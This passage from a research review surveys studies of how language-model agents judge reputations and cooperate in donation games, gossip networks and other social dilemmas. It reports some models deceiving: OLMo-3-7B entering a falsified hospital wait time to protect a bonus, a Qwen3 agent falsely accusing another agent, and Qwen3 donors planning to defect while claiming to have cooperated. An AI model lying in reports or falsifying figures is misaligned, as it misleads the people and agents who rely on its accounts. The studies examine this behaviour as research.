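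The game has three players. Each can pay 1 into a pool, and the total is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally. The actor's label is good or bad, and the other two players' labels are both good, both bad, or one of each. The actor can either pay or not, which makes 12 cases to judge.

Wei and colleagues first searched for rules that would sustain cooperation in this game with public reputations. The 128 most successful rules all follow a principle the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute when both of the others are good, and it must be acceptable for a good player to hold back when exactly one of them is bad. The case of two bad players hardly matters, because defectors in a cooperative population rarely meet each other.

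They then asked the language models about each case 50 times, with three kinds of prompt:

- The basic prompt described the game, the act and everyone's labels.
- The leading-eight prompt added what those eight rules have in common, including that a good actor may refuse a bad recipient.
- The moral-information prompt asked for verdicts that would sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and mentioned that holding back can be an acceptable sanction.

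Under the basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, which is close to image scoring. The actor's own status therefore made little difference, even though the prompt included instructions to consider how the actor's label "shapes expectations" and not to let any single reason settle the verdict.

Under the other two prompts, the models more often approved of holding back when both of the other players were bad. They did so for good and bad actors alike, so the change came mainly from the other players' reputations. When only one of the other players was bad, the models excused a good actor for holding back only in a minority of runs. Wei and colleagues conclude that cooperation based on these verdicts would be vulnerable to free riders.

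The models' reluctance is easy to understand, however. Unlike a donor who refuses a bad recipient, a player who holds back from a shared pool also harms the good player in the group. The theory requires this, but a person might well object to it too.

In the main test, Wei and colleagues called the two acts X and Y to avoid the moral overtones of "cooperate" and "defect", and a second test with those words gave a similar pattern. But even the neutral version described X as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome, which already sounds admirable. The 50 repetitions are also weaker evidence of robustness than they may seem, because they used fixed prompts at a temperature of zero and so mostly measure whether a model repeats its answer.

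GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look more like image scorers than the trend among earlier models would predict. This might be due to the type of game or to the question asked. Pires and colleagues asked for an opinion of the donor, whereas Wei and colleagues asked whether the action was acceptable. The question could matter because a judge can think it was wrong to hold back without thinking badly of the person who did so.

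### From single acts to a person

Two other 2026 studies look at how models judge people rather than acts. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had models compare people who were each described by one of 229 acts, used the comparisons to rate each act, and then asked the models about people who had done several things. The models mostly added up the acts. This is close to the original form of image scoring, in which each agent has a running total. It suggests that a judge with access to a long record might not need a strict label of good or bad.

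Models can also agree with people about character while disagreeing about motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how five models and people judged whistleblowers. The models roughly reproduced the human pattern of character ratings, but attributed more public-spirited and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did. Such a model could match human verdicts in a test and still differ from them when the verdict depends on why a donor refused.

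### Does a verdict predict conduct?

A judging rule extracted from an agent might also predict whom the agent will help, and some evidence supports this. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. The models' answers to "Do you report it?" were close to their answers to "Is it right to report it?", and further from their predictions of what people do. But both answers are only statements, so they don't show whether a model would act as it says.

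In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) separated judging from choosing more carefully. Each of 248 scenarios had two versions. In the first, the model judged what a third person should do, and in the second, it took that person's place and picked an option. For example, in one scenario Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for her job depends on reporting less than 30 minutes. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When put in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

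OLMo-3-7B acted against its own verdict in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. Llama 3.1 8B also showed a gap between judgment and action, but Qwen 2.5 7B showed none that the test could detect. Pires and colleagues included both Llama and Qwen among the 21 models they tested, and a rule extracted from a model's judgments may predict Qwen's actions better than Llama's. Tulu 3, which a different developer trained from the same underlying Llama weights, showed no gap either, which suggests that the later stages of training cause the gap. Asking the models to reason about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their verdicts.

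These choices were still answers to multiple-choice questions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents with conflicting goals or under social pressure.

A model's judgment of someone may also have no effect on how it treats them, even when the model has no temptation to misbehave. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models cases in which two patients needed the same scarce treatment and one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or similar behaviour. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the treatment to the other patient, but the models usually preferred to choose at random. When the models were allowed to reason at length, their responsibility ratings moved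 closer to the human ones, but their allocations, if anything, moved further towards chance.

In donation game terms, these models would be observers that form clear judgments of others but do not use them when deciding whom to help. If every donor behaved this way, a good reputation would bring no benefit, even if the community kept accurate records. But medicine has strong norms of equal treatment, and the same models might act on a bad reputation when deciding whom to lend money to.

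## Simulations in which language-model agents see past actions

Several research groups give a language-model agent a record of its partner's past actions, or a score computed from that record, and let it decide how to treat the partner. They don't ask the agent for verdicts, which avoids the gap between its verdicts and its conduct. The agent must judge for itself, and researchers can infer its rule only from its choices and any strategy it writes down.

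### A donation game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents running on the same model play a donation game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each round, half the agents are donors. Each donor chooses how many of its units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. Donors and recipients then swap roles. Over 12 rounds no agent meets the same partner twice, which rules out direct reciprocity, and the agents don't know when the game will end.

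A donor sees a short chain of past gifts. If it meets A in round 4, it learns what percentage of its resources A gave to B in round 3, what B gave to C in round 2, and what C gave to D in round 1. The chain goes back at most three rounds and includes only A's latest gift. Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the least information that would allow justified defection to emerge, since the donor can check whether A was stingy towards someone who had been stingy. In informal trials, the models could not make use of a full record.

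Before the game, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence, which it sees again whenever it is its turn to give. After the game, the six agents with the most resources go on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modify those strategies to make their own. In most evolutionary models, agents copy a strategy exactly or pick a new one at random. Here a language model writes the new versions, so the changes may be biased in one direction.

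### Results by model

Resources compound in this game, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If everyone always gave everything, agents would end with 30,720 units on average. If everyone always gave the same smaller share, the average would be about 3,500 units at 75%, 390 at 50% and 19 at 10%. Raising the share from 50% to 75% therefore multiplies the average score by about nine.

Vallinder and Hughes (2025), a short conference version with the same title, graphs average resources on scales that end at 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. These upper limits correspond to constant gifts of about 80%, 55% and 20%. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

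| Model | Trend over ten generations | Change in average gift per generation (best run) | Encounters with punishment, when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No consistent trend | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Down in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% |

When Pires and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge donors, it approved of nearly everyone who helped. But GPT-4o agents gave less over time and ended up giving very little. A model's judgments of donors are therefore not a reliable guide to how its agents will act.

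Runs of the same model also differed greatly. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations that start below some threshold of generosity are bound to end in mutual defection. With only five runs, though, there is a one in ten chance that the two least generous populations would be the two that failed, even if initial generosity had no effect.

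It is also unclear how much of Claude's rise came from selection. In six generations of its best run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. This happened in only two generations for GPT-4o, but the effect looked weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude's rise came mostly from new agents rewriting that advice, it reflects how Claude edits advice more than how well reputation rewards giving. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing this by putting new agents into a fixed population, but they have not done so.

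In another version, a donor could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average scores rose somewhat, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven and wasted resources doing so. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, or about 4 of 7,200 if that figure covers all five runs. Claude's scores may have risen because the threat deterred stingy agents, or because the new runs started better.

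### A strategy from the tenth generation

One Claude agent in the tenth generation gave 62% in the first round. After that, it took a "weighted average (76% on A's donation, 19% on B's, 5% on C's)", added 19 percentage points and kept the result between 28% and 89%. It used a harsher formula for partners whose last gift was below 24%, but still gave 25% to a partner that had given nothing. It also made a few minor adjustments.

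This is mostly action-based judging on a fine scale, because three quarters of the weight falls on what A did. The weight on B's gift makes it slightly recipient-sensitive, but penalizes justified defection. Suppose B has given nothing, and A follows the strategy and gives B 25%. A's next donor counts both A's low gift and B's failure to give against A, and gives A only 42%. If A had given B 89%, it would have received 89%.

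If A and its next donor each have 100 units, A saves 64 by being stingy to B and then loses 93. A therefore does better by being generous to B, a known cheat, which is the usual problem with image scoring.

The damage also spreads, because the donor that gave A 42% now looks stingy too. The next gifts along the chain are 56%, 71% and 86%, before they return to 89%. Under image scoring with two labels, only another mistake can end such a chain, but here the extra 19 points end it after a few encounters.

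No other strategy that Vallinder and Hughes print explicitly excuses a low gift to a stingy recipient, although the agents had the information to do so. Shortening the chain to A's gift alone weakened cooperation among Claude agents and ended Gemini's gains. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer chain may allow more complex norms, or that donors may just learn from it how generous the population is. The quoted strategy fits the second explanation better, since it includes B's and C's gifts in an average.

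### Newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of this experiment on newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extends another benchmark to four models released in 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But that benchmark is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where direct reciprocity can be enough to sustain cooperation.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, play four social dilemmas with one another. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. In the reputation conditions, partners changed every round, and agents saw what their current partner had done in the last three rounds. In one of these conditions, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners, of those partners' earlier partners, and so on.

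The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game with no record | 0.07 |
| New partners, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partners, with earlier partners' records as well | 0.23 |
| The same partner throughout | 0.59 |

Seeing records of past actions helped agents, but less than meeting the same partner again did. Payoffs were lower when agents saw the additional records needed for judging actors, but this drop is smaller than the margins of error and could be noise. The average fell for all six models, but because the models played one another, this is weaker evidence than six independent drops would be.

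Tewolde and colleagues show that rational agents could sustain full cooperation in both reputation conditions, so the incentives did not prevent it. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which looks like ordinary image scoring. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so an agent had little to gain by building a good record.

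Vallinder and Hughes found the opposite when they lengthened the chain. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Tewolde and colleagues used mostly newer models, mixed them in one population and gave the agents no inherited strategies.

Without any record of past actions, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that reasoning models cooperate less and enforce norms less across six games. In *CoopEval*, however, the newer models without reasoning defected as well.

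### A partner's score and one's own

Reputation sustains cooperation only if agents both treat partners according to their records and protect their own records. An average cooperation rate does not distinguish between these two habits. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measured them separately in five small open models. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think), and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B).

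Each test was a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got none. The model saw the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short history of cooperation and defection that matched it. In half the tests, the model was told that future opponents would see its choice and that the choice would raise or lower its own score by one. In the other half, its choice was anonymous.

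| Difference in cooperation rate | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Partners scoring +3 to +5, compared with −5 to −3 | 53 points | 37 points |
| Public choices, compared with private ones | 12 points | 4 points |

Both groups acted on the partner's reputation, which a payoff calculation for one round would not support. Defecting yields the highest payoff against a partner who cooperates, so the temptation to defect should be strongest against a high scorer. The private tests gave slight evidence of this temptation, as reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with +5 than against one with +4.

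The models did much less to protect their own scores, and the instruction-tuned ones sometimes cooperated more in private than in public. The two rows are not on the same scale, because the first compares opposite ends of a range of scores and the second measures the effect of a short notice. The notice also mentioned future opponents, but the game lasted only one round, so a good score could not benefit the model, and a model that ignored the notice may have understood the game.

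Agents that discriminate this much would give others a reason to protect their reputations. In a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, raising the chance of being helped by 53 percentage points is worth about 1.6 in the next encounter, and raising it by 37 points is worth 1.1. Both exceed the cost of helping if one act is enough to turn a low reputation into a high one, but on the scale Jung and colleagues used, this takes several acts.

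All the judging in these tests is action-based by design. A partner's score counts its actions regardless of whom it met, and the notice stated that any defection would lose a point, even one against a partner with a score of −5. Jung and colleagues did not test whether the models excuse justified defection, which would require showing them two partners with the same score, one of whom had defected only against defectors.

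They also report that reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time when they had no information about the partner, compared with 20% for the other models. This comparison is weak because the tests included only ten such cases.

### One added sentence

Jung and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's reasoning in repeated games and found that it calculated the payoff of a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always looks better. This calculation ignores how the partner reacts. For example, one programmed partner in the study keeps cooperating with an agent that cooperates, which earns the agent 3 points per round. The same partner cooperates only about 31% of the time with an agent that always defects, which earns that agent about 2.2 points per round.

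Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total score. They measured how much more the model cooperated with generous partners than with exploitative ones over 30 rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the difference rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed and still cooperated slightly more with the exploitative partners.

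In their conclusion, Jung and colleagues describe this sentence as a reminder that present actions affect future reputations. The sentence does not mention reputations, however, and they report its effect only for repeated games and for groups with anonymous partners. It is therefore still unknown whether the sentence would make a model act to protect its public score.

The effect shows how much the results can depend on a prompt. A model that defects in one of these games may be responding to the time horizon the prompt suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when they showed the models shorter records, and also when they told the models that the game was less likely to continue. The first result may mean that the models handle long records badly. The second contradicts the theory, in which a reputation is worth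 more when the game is likely to last longer.

### Defectors and drift

Vallinder and Hughes never placed a defector in their populations. Every agent in a run used the same model, so Claude agents never met agents like the late GPT-4o agent that offered strangers only 6%. On paper, a large population following the Claude strategy quoted earlier would raise its gifts from 62% to 89% by the third round, and agents would end with about 9,700 units on average. A lone agent that never gives would end with about 5,400. The strategy therefore resists a single defector, even though donors still give that defector a quarter of their resources.

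It has less protection against agents that always give 89%, which do better than its followers once a few defectors appear. These constant givers could spread and let defection return, as unconditional cooperators did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Ten generations would probably be too few to see this.

The mixed population in *CoopEval* is closer to a test with defectors, because some of its members regularly defected in the first round. Tewolde and colleagues used an evolutionary analysis to see which models would spread under the other arrangements, but they could not apply it to reputation.

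Jung and colleagues planted cooperators instead of a defector. In groups of five copies of a model, they instructed two to keep cooperating even when occasionally betrayed. Compared with groups without such cooperators, the other three members cooperated about 9 percentage points more if they were reasoning models and about 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned models. All partners were anonymous, so these differences did not depend on individual reputations.

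The records in these studies are also accurate. *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* notes that Vallinder and Hughes give their agents centralised access to other agents' interactions. No agent misperceives a gift or hears a false report, so these populations never experience the errors that make stern judging fail when opinions are private.

Even with perfect records, strategies drifted between generations. In the published examples, Claude's opening gift rose from 40% in the first generation to between 55% and 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from about 20% to between 1% and 6%. Several Gemini populations became more generous for a while and then collapsed, so they would have looked cooperative in a test that ended earlier.

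## Simulations in which language-model agents pass on verdicts

An agent that cannot see a stranger's past actions can still learn about the stranger from another agent's opinion. An opinion can include the reason for an act, which a bare score leaves out, but it can also be mistaken or dishonest.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gossip can sustain cooperation, using a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). In the main experiment, nine agents running on the same model play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. No pair meets twice, and agents alternate between giving and receiving. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message about the donor. Every message goes into a permanent public log, which donors read before deciding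 whether to help.

Messages tend to mix an account of the act with a verdict on it, and sometimes on the person. A neutral message might report only that the donor paid 1 and the recipient received 5, while a critical one might warn that the donor's selfishness "threatens the very foundation of cooperation".

Zhu and colleagues told the agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with a discount factor γ that was normally 0.99. They also said that the game would continue indefinitely, but it stopped after 36 rounds, when every possible pair had met once and each agent had been a donor four times and a recipient four times.

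### What gossip can guarantee

Zhu and colleagues first worked out what rational agents would do. If the agents know which round is the last, they all defect throughout, even when everyone can see every act. They also all defect if the game has no end but nobody reports anything. With public gossip and no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if

γ ≥ c/b

which is 0.2 here. This is essentially the condition that Geng and colleagues found for learning agents who can see reputations.

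The proof uses a simple strategy. Donors help anyone whom nobody has reported for defecting, and permanently refuse everyone else. Recipients always report truthfully. A donor who helps then alternates between paying c and receiving b, for a discounted total of

(γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

while a donor who defects gets nothing from then on. Helping is worth about 198 at γ = 0.99 and 2 at γ = 0.5, but −0.5 at γ = 0.1.

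The guarantee is limited. Truthful reporting is part of the strategy, but recipients' own payoffs don't depend on what they report about others, so they gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Zhu and colleagues also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that gossip can sustain cooperation.

The proof by Zhu and colleagues also has a gap, because it does not check the case of justified defection. Suppose someone has reported Max for defecting, and Emma is now his donor. The strategy requires her to refuse. Max truthfully reports the refusal, and all later donors then refuse Emma. If she helped Max instead, she would lose 1 but keep her good reputation, which is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 on her next turn alone. Emma therefore does better by helping a known defector, just as under image scoring. Donors could avoid the problem by excusing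 refusals of reported defectors, as simple standing does, and the public log contains the information they would need.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested four chat models and four that they classed as reasoning models, running each condition five times. DeepSeek-V3.1 is in both groups because it can run with or without extended reasoning. The table shows how often donors helped.

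| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, last round known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chat | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, chat | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
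| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models. However, agents in the comparison group knew nothing about anyone they had not met, so the result shows that information helps but not that opinions work better than a record of acts.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning follow their incentives more closely when deciding whether to cooperate. With gossip and γ = 0.99, the reasoning models helped about as often as the chat models, 85% of the time on average compared with 87%. In the last two columns, where cooperating isn't in an agent's interest, the reasoning models almost always defected, except for Kimi K2 at γ = 0.1, while GPT-4o mini still helped nearly everyone. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, because the underlying model is the same in both rows. At γ = 0.1, it helped 27% of the time without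 extended reasoning and never with it.

This qualifies earlier findings that reasoning models cooperate less, since at least some cooperate readily when a good reputation is worth having. But Zhu and colleagues helped the agents a good deal by telling them to maximise their own long-run payoffs and explaining how game theorists check whether a strategy is stable. Without that explanation, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated fully. Cooperation fell from 94% to 58% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 73% to 46% for Kimi K2, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini.

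The two groups also gossiped differently about donors who refused to help, though both praised nearly all who did help. The reasoning models criticised refusers in about three quarters of cases, whereas the chat models gave neutral reports in a similar share. Later donors can still take a neutral report as a warning if they draw their own conclusions from it.

Results varied more in three other games. In a version of the donation game where both partners decide at the same time, cooperation rates when agents could gossip ranged from 17% for Llama 4 Maverick to 100% for DeepSeek with reasoning. In an investment game, the investor's stake triples and the partner decides how much to return. DeepSeek with reasoning invested 70% of its resources when agents could gossip and nothing when they could not, while Kimi K2 invested nothing in either case.

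The last game was a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which buyers reviewed sellers. DeepSeek sellers with reasoning supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them. Reviews hardly affected quality for o4-mini, because its sellers already supplied high-quality goods 82% of the time without them.

### Defectors and liars

To see whether gossip protects a group, Zhu and colleagues added a "greedy" agent that always defected. In the donation game, donors helped it in 0% to 31% of encounters, depending on the model, and helped each other in 60% to 100%. Some help to the greedy agent was unavoidable because its first partners had no reports about it. When Zhu and colleagues let the greedy agent interact more often, the others cooperated with it less.

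The results were less reassuring in the simultaneous game. According to the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek agents without reasoning cooperated with the greedy agent every time, but with one another only 68% of the time. Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick agents also cooperated with the greedy agent at least as often as with agents running the same model.

The greedy agent also never gossiped, so a donor who refused it received no bad report, and the problem Emma faced with Max did not arise. The test shows that agents can shun a defector, but not whether they would excuse each other for doing so if the defector complained.

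In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking reports against other reports and against their own experience.

Two liars may be too few to mislead a group of nine. Suppose that they always lie and that each pair of agents meets once. An honest agent has four turns as donor, on average one of them with a liar as recipient, so it gets three true reports for each false one. Each liar also has four turns as donor, and its accomplice can give it false praise at most once. Readers who go by the majority of reports will usually be right about both honest agents and liars. They would do worse if liars made up most of the group, or if an exposed liar could return under a new name.

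### Written reputations and broken links

Agents in ALIGN can't choose their partners, so they can punish someone only by refusing to help. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents avoid each other as well. Their system, RepuNet, has 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some have prosocial personalities and others are self-interested, and no two agents are linked at the start.

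After each encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and gives it a score between −1 and +1, taking its previous assessment into account. In one assessment, an agent wrote, "James is too self-centered, often prioritizing his interests over the community's needs." The agent judged James's character without listing what he did. Each agent also assesses its own reputation, then decides whether to form or keep a link to its partner. A link means that the agent is willing to meet the partner again.

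An agent that is pleased or displeased with a partner can gossip about that partner to a third agent. The listener updates its assessment of the absent agent and may cut its link to it, but gossip cannot create a link to an agent the listener has never met. The language model makes all these decisions without a formula or fixed judging rule.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Jung and colleagues used. In the second, agents talked to each other and decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme. In the third, an agent promised to share the proceeds of another agent's investment, then kept or broke its promise. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows average rates of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds.

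| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without written reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation rates by only 2 to 4 points, about as much as the margins of error. Removing written reputations lowered them far more. Ren and colleagues say cooperation then fell below 20%, but their figures show rates that low only when gossip was missing too.

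RepuNet therefore depended mainly on what agents concluded from their own encounters. This is closer to direct reciprocity with a choice of partners than to indirect reciprocity. Gossip seems to have helped more when agents had no written reputations. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 46% of the time with gossip alone and 9% with neither gossip nor written reputations, but the gossip-only results varied widely between runs.

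Gossip may have added so little partly because of its content. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of it was positive, unlike human gossip as Ren and colleagues describe it. Listeners could not act on praise by forming a link with a stranger, and they heard few warnings that might have led them to cut an existing link. Even so, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated.

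### One false accusation

ALIGN produced at least one false accusation even though no agent had been planted to lie. Jack paid 1 to help Kate, an agent running on Qwen3-235B, but Kate announced that Jack had defected and advised others to refuse him "until he demonstrates a willingness to reciprocate".

The lie's effect depends on how the other agents use the log. Suppose first that they follow the strategy from the proof. Luke, the next donor to meet Jack, refuses to help him. Jack truthfully reports this, so Luke gets a bad report too. Emma then meets Luke, refuses him and also gets a bad report. Each agent with a bad report causes its next donor to get one. If those donors all had clean records until then, the number of agents with bad reports would double each time all of those agents had taken a turn as recipient. One lie could therefore leave eight of the nine agents with bad reports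 after three such rounds, even though every later report was true.

If donors excuse anyone who refuses a reported defector, Luke keeps his good name and the false report harms only Jack. This recipient-sensitive rule spreads errors when opinions are private, but here it limits the error because everyone reads the same log and, except perhaps for Jack, agrees that Luke had a reason to refuse. Jack knows that Kate's report was false, so he may consider Luke's refusal unjustified and write a harsh message about him.

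Jack's chances of recovery depend on the design. Under the strategy from the proof, he cannot recover, because one bad report is permanent. If donors instead count good reports minus bad ones, Kate's lie puts him at −1, and helping three more recipients brings him to +2 instead of the +4 he deserves. Agents in ALIGN alternate between roles, so he soon gets a chance to help someone, even if everyone refuses to help him in the meantime.

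The agents in ALIGN are free to weigh reports in this way, and Kate's message set a condition for forgiving Jack. But nobody can delete her accusation, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how wrongly accused agents fared. Wrongful accusations were probably rare in the donation game, where at least 97% of messages about donors who helped were praise. The lay summary of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* nevertheless calls for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

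One safeguard would be to let Jack give his own account. Zhu and colleagues tested a version in which donors also reported on themselves, and some donors lied. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave later donors unsure which report to believe. Cooperation fell from 69% to 0% among Qwen3 agents and from 94% to 15% among Llama 4 Maverick agents. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini remained highly cooperative and almost always reported truthfully. Self-reports may therefore help an honest agent only if others can easily tell its claims from a defector's.

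In RepuNet, a listener who believed a false accusation against Jack would lower his score and might cut the link to him. A good encounter or favourable gossip could raise the score again, but without the link, the listener would be less likely to meet Jack and discover the mistake. Jack's recovery would depend on keeping other partners who could see how he behaved and speak well of him. Ren and colleagues did not plant false accusations in their main experiments, so how well agents recover from them is unknown.

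### Visible and hidden moral types

A label for someone's character need not come from gossip. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which the program itself could tell agents what kind of person each of the others was. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- Selfish agents cared only about themselves.
- Kin-focused agents cared about their relatives.
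- Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar moral concern for others.
- Universal agents cared about everyone.

The agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, talked, robbed and fought. They could also have children, who inherited their type. In one setting, all agents could see accurate labels of each other's types. In another, the types were hidden and agents had to infer them from behaviour. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

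| Moral type | Types visible (8 runs) | Types hidden (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Kin-focused | 6 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| Reciprocal | 2 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
| Universal | 4 (50%) | 4 (100%) |

Selfish agents died out in every run in which types were hidden because, according to Zhou and colleagues, their aggression soon exposed them. Universal agents survived in all of these runs. They helped every type, so they lost nothing by not knowing which type they were dealing with, and their behaviour was hard to misread. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost potential partners, which Zhou and colleagues call the "cost of moral judgment".

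The results give this explanation only limited support. Universal agents survived in 8 of the 12 runs, including all four with hidden types. If hiding the types had made no difference, the chance of this would still have been about 14%. Reciprocal agents should have suffered most from misjudgments, yet they survived in a larger share of the runs with hidden types than of those with visible types.

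Zhou and colleagues also say that universal agents did best when agents had less time to communicate. But in that setting universal agents survived in two of four runs and reciprocal agents in three.

The labels may also have added little to what agents could learn from behaviour. In the visible setting, GPT-5 identified agents' types from their behaviour with about 89% accuracy. An agent inside the simulation had less information, since it saw only recent events and had to rely on its own memory for the rest. Correct labels would be most useful to an agent meeting another for the first time, when it had no behaviour to judge.

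### Comparing records with verdicts

None of these three studies compared giving agents a record of another agent's acts with giving them a verdict on its character, while keeping everything else the same. Zhu and colleagues compared gossip with silence. They analysed a game in which everyone can see every act, but their experiments with language models did not include that condition. Zhou and colleagues added correct labels to whatever agents could already observe. When Ren and colleagues removed written reputations, they also removed the information that agents normally used to choose partners.

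The nearest thing to such a comparison is another test of ALIGN, in which recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a message. Zhu and colleagues first told the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. Four models did as well as with full messages, or slightly better. The other four cooperated less:

| Model | Full messages | 1 or 0, meaning agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% |
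| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that simple signals cannot fully replace language. Their evidence is modest because results for these four models varied a lot between runs. Cooperation fell much further when the agents had not agreed what the signals meant, to 20% for o4-mini and 3% for Kimi K2. The Q-learners had similar trouble with labels that had no fixed meaning. Words like "generous" and "selfish" avoid this problem because language models already treat the first as praise and the second as criticism.

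Even this test compares a long verdict with a short one, because a 1 is still the recipient's opinion, and a recipient can send it after a refusal. To compare verdicts with records, researchers would need to show donors the same history in both forms, with the same number of errors. The record would have to include whom each donor had refused. Otherwise, the verdict could reflect that a defection was justified when donors couldn't tell this from the record.

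Comparing ALIGN with the studies of past actions can't fill this gap. The agents in *CoopEval* did much worse with records than most ALIGN agents did with gossip, but the two studies used different models, games and prompts, any of which could explain the difference.

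## Reputation systems for AI agents in use

In the gossip experiments, each agent kept one name throughout, so a report about Jack always reached donors who later met Jack. Outside an experiment, people can copy, update or rename software, and a record of past conduct is useless if observers don't know whose conduct it describes.

### What counts as the actor

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes six possible answers to the question of what an AI agent is: the model's weights, one running instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of versions, a character, or the whole system around the model.

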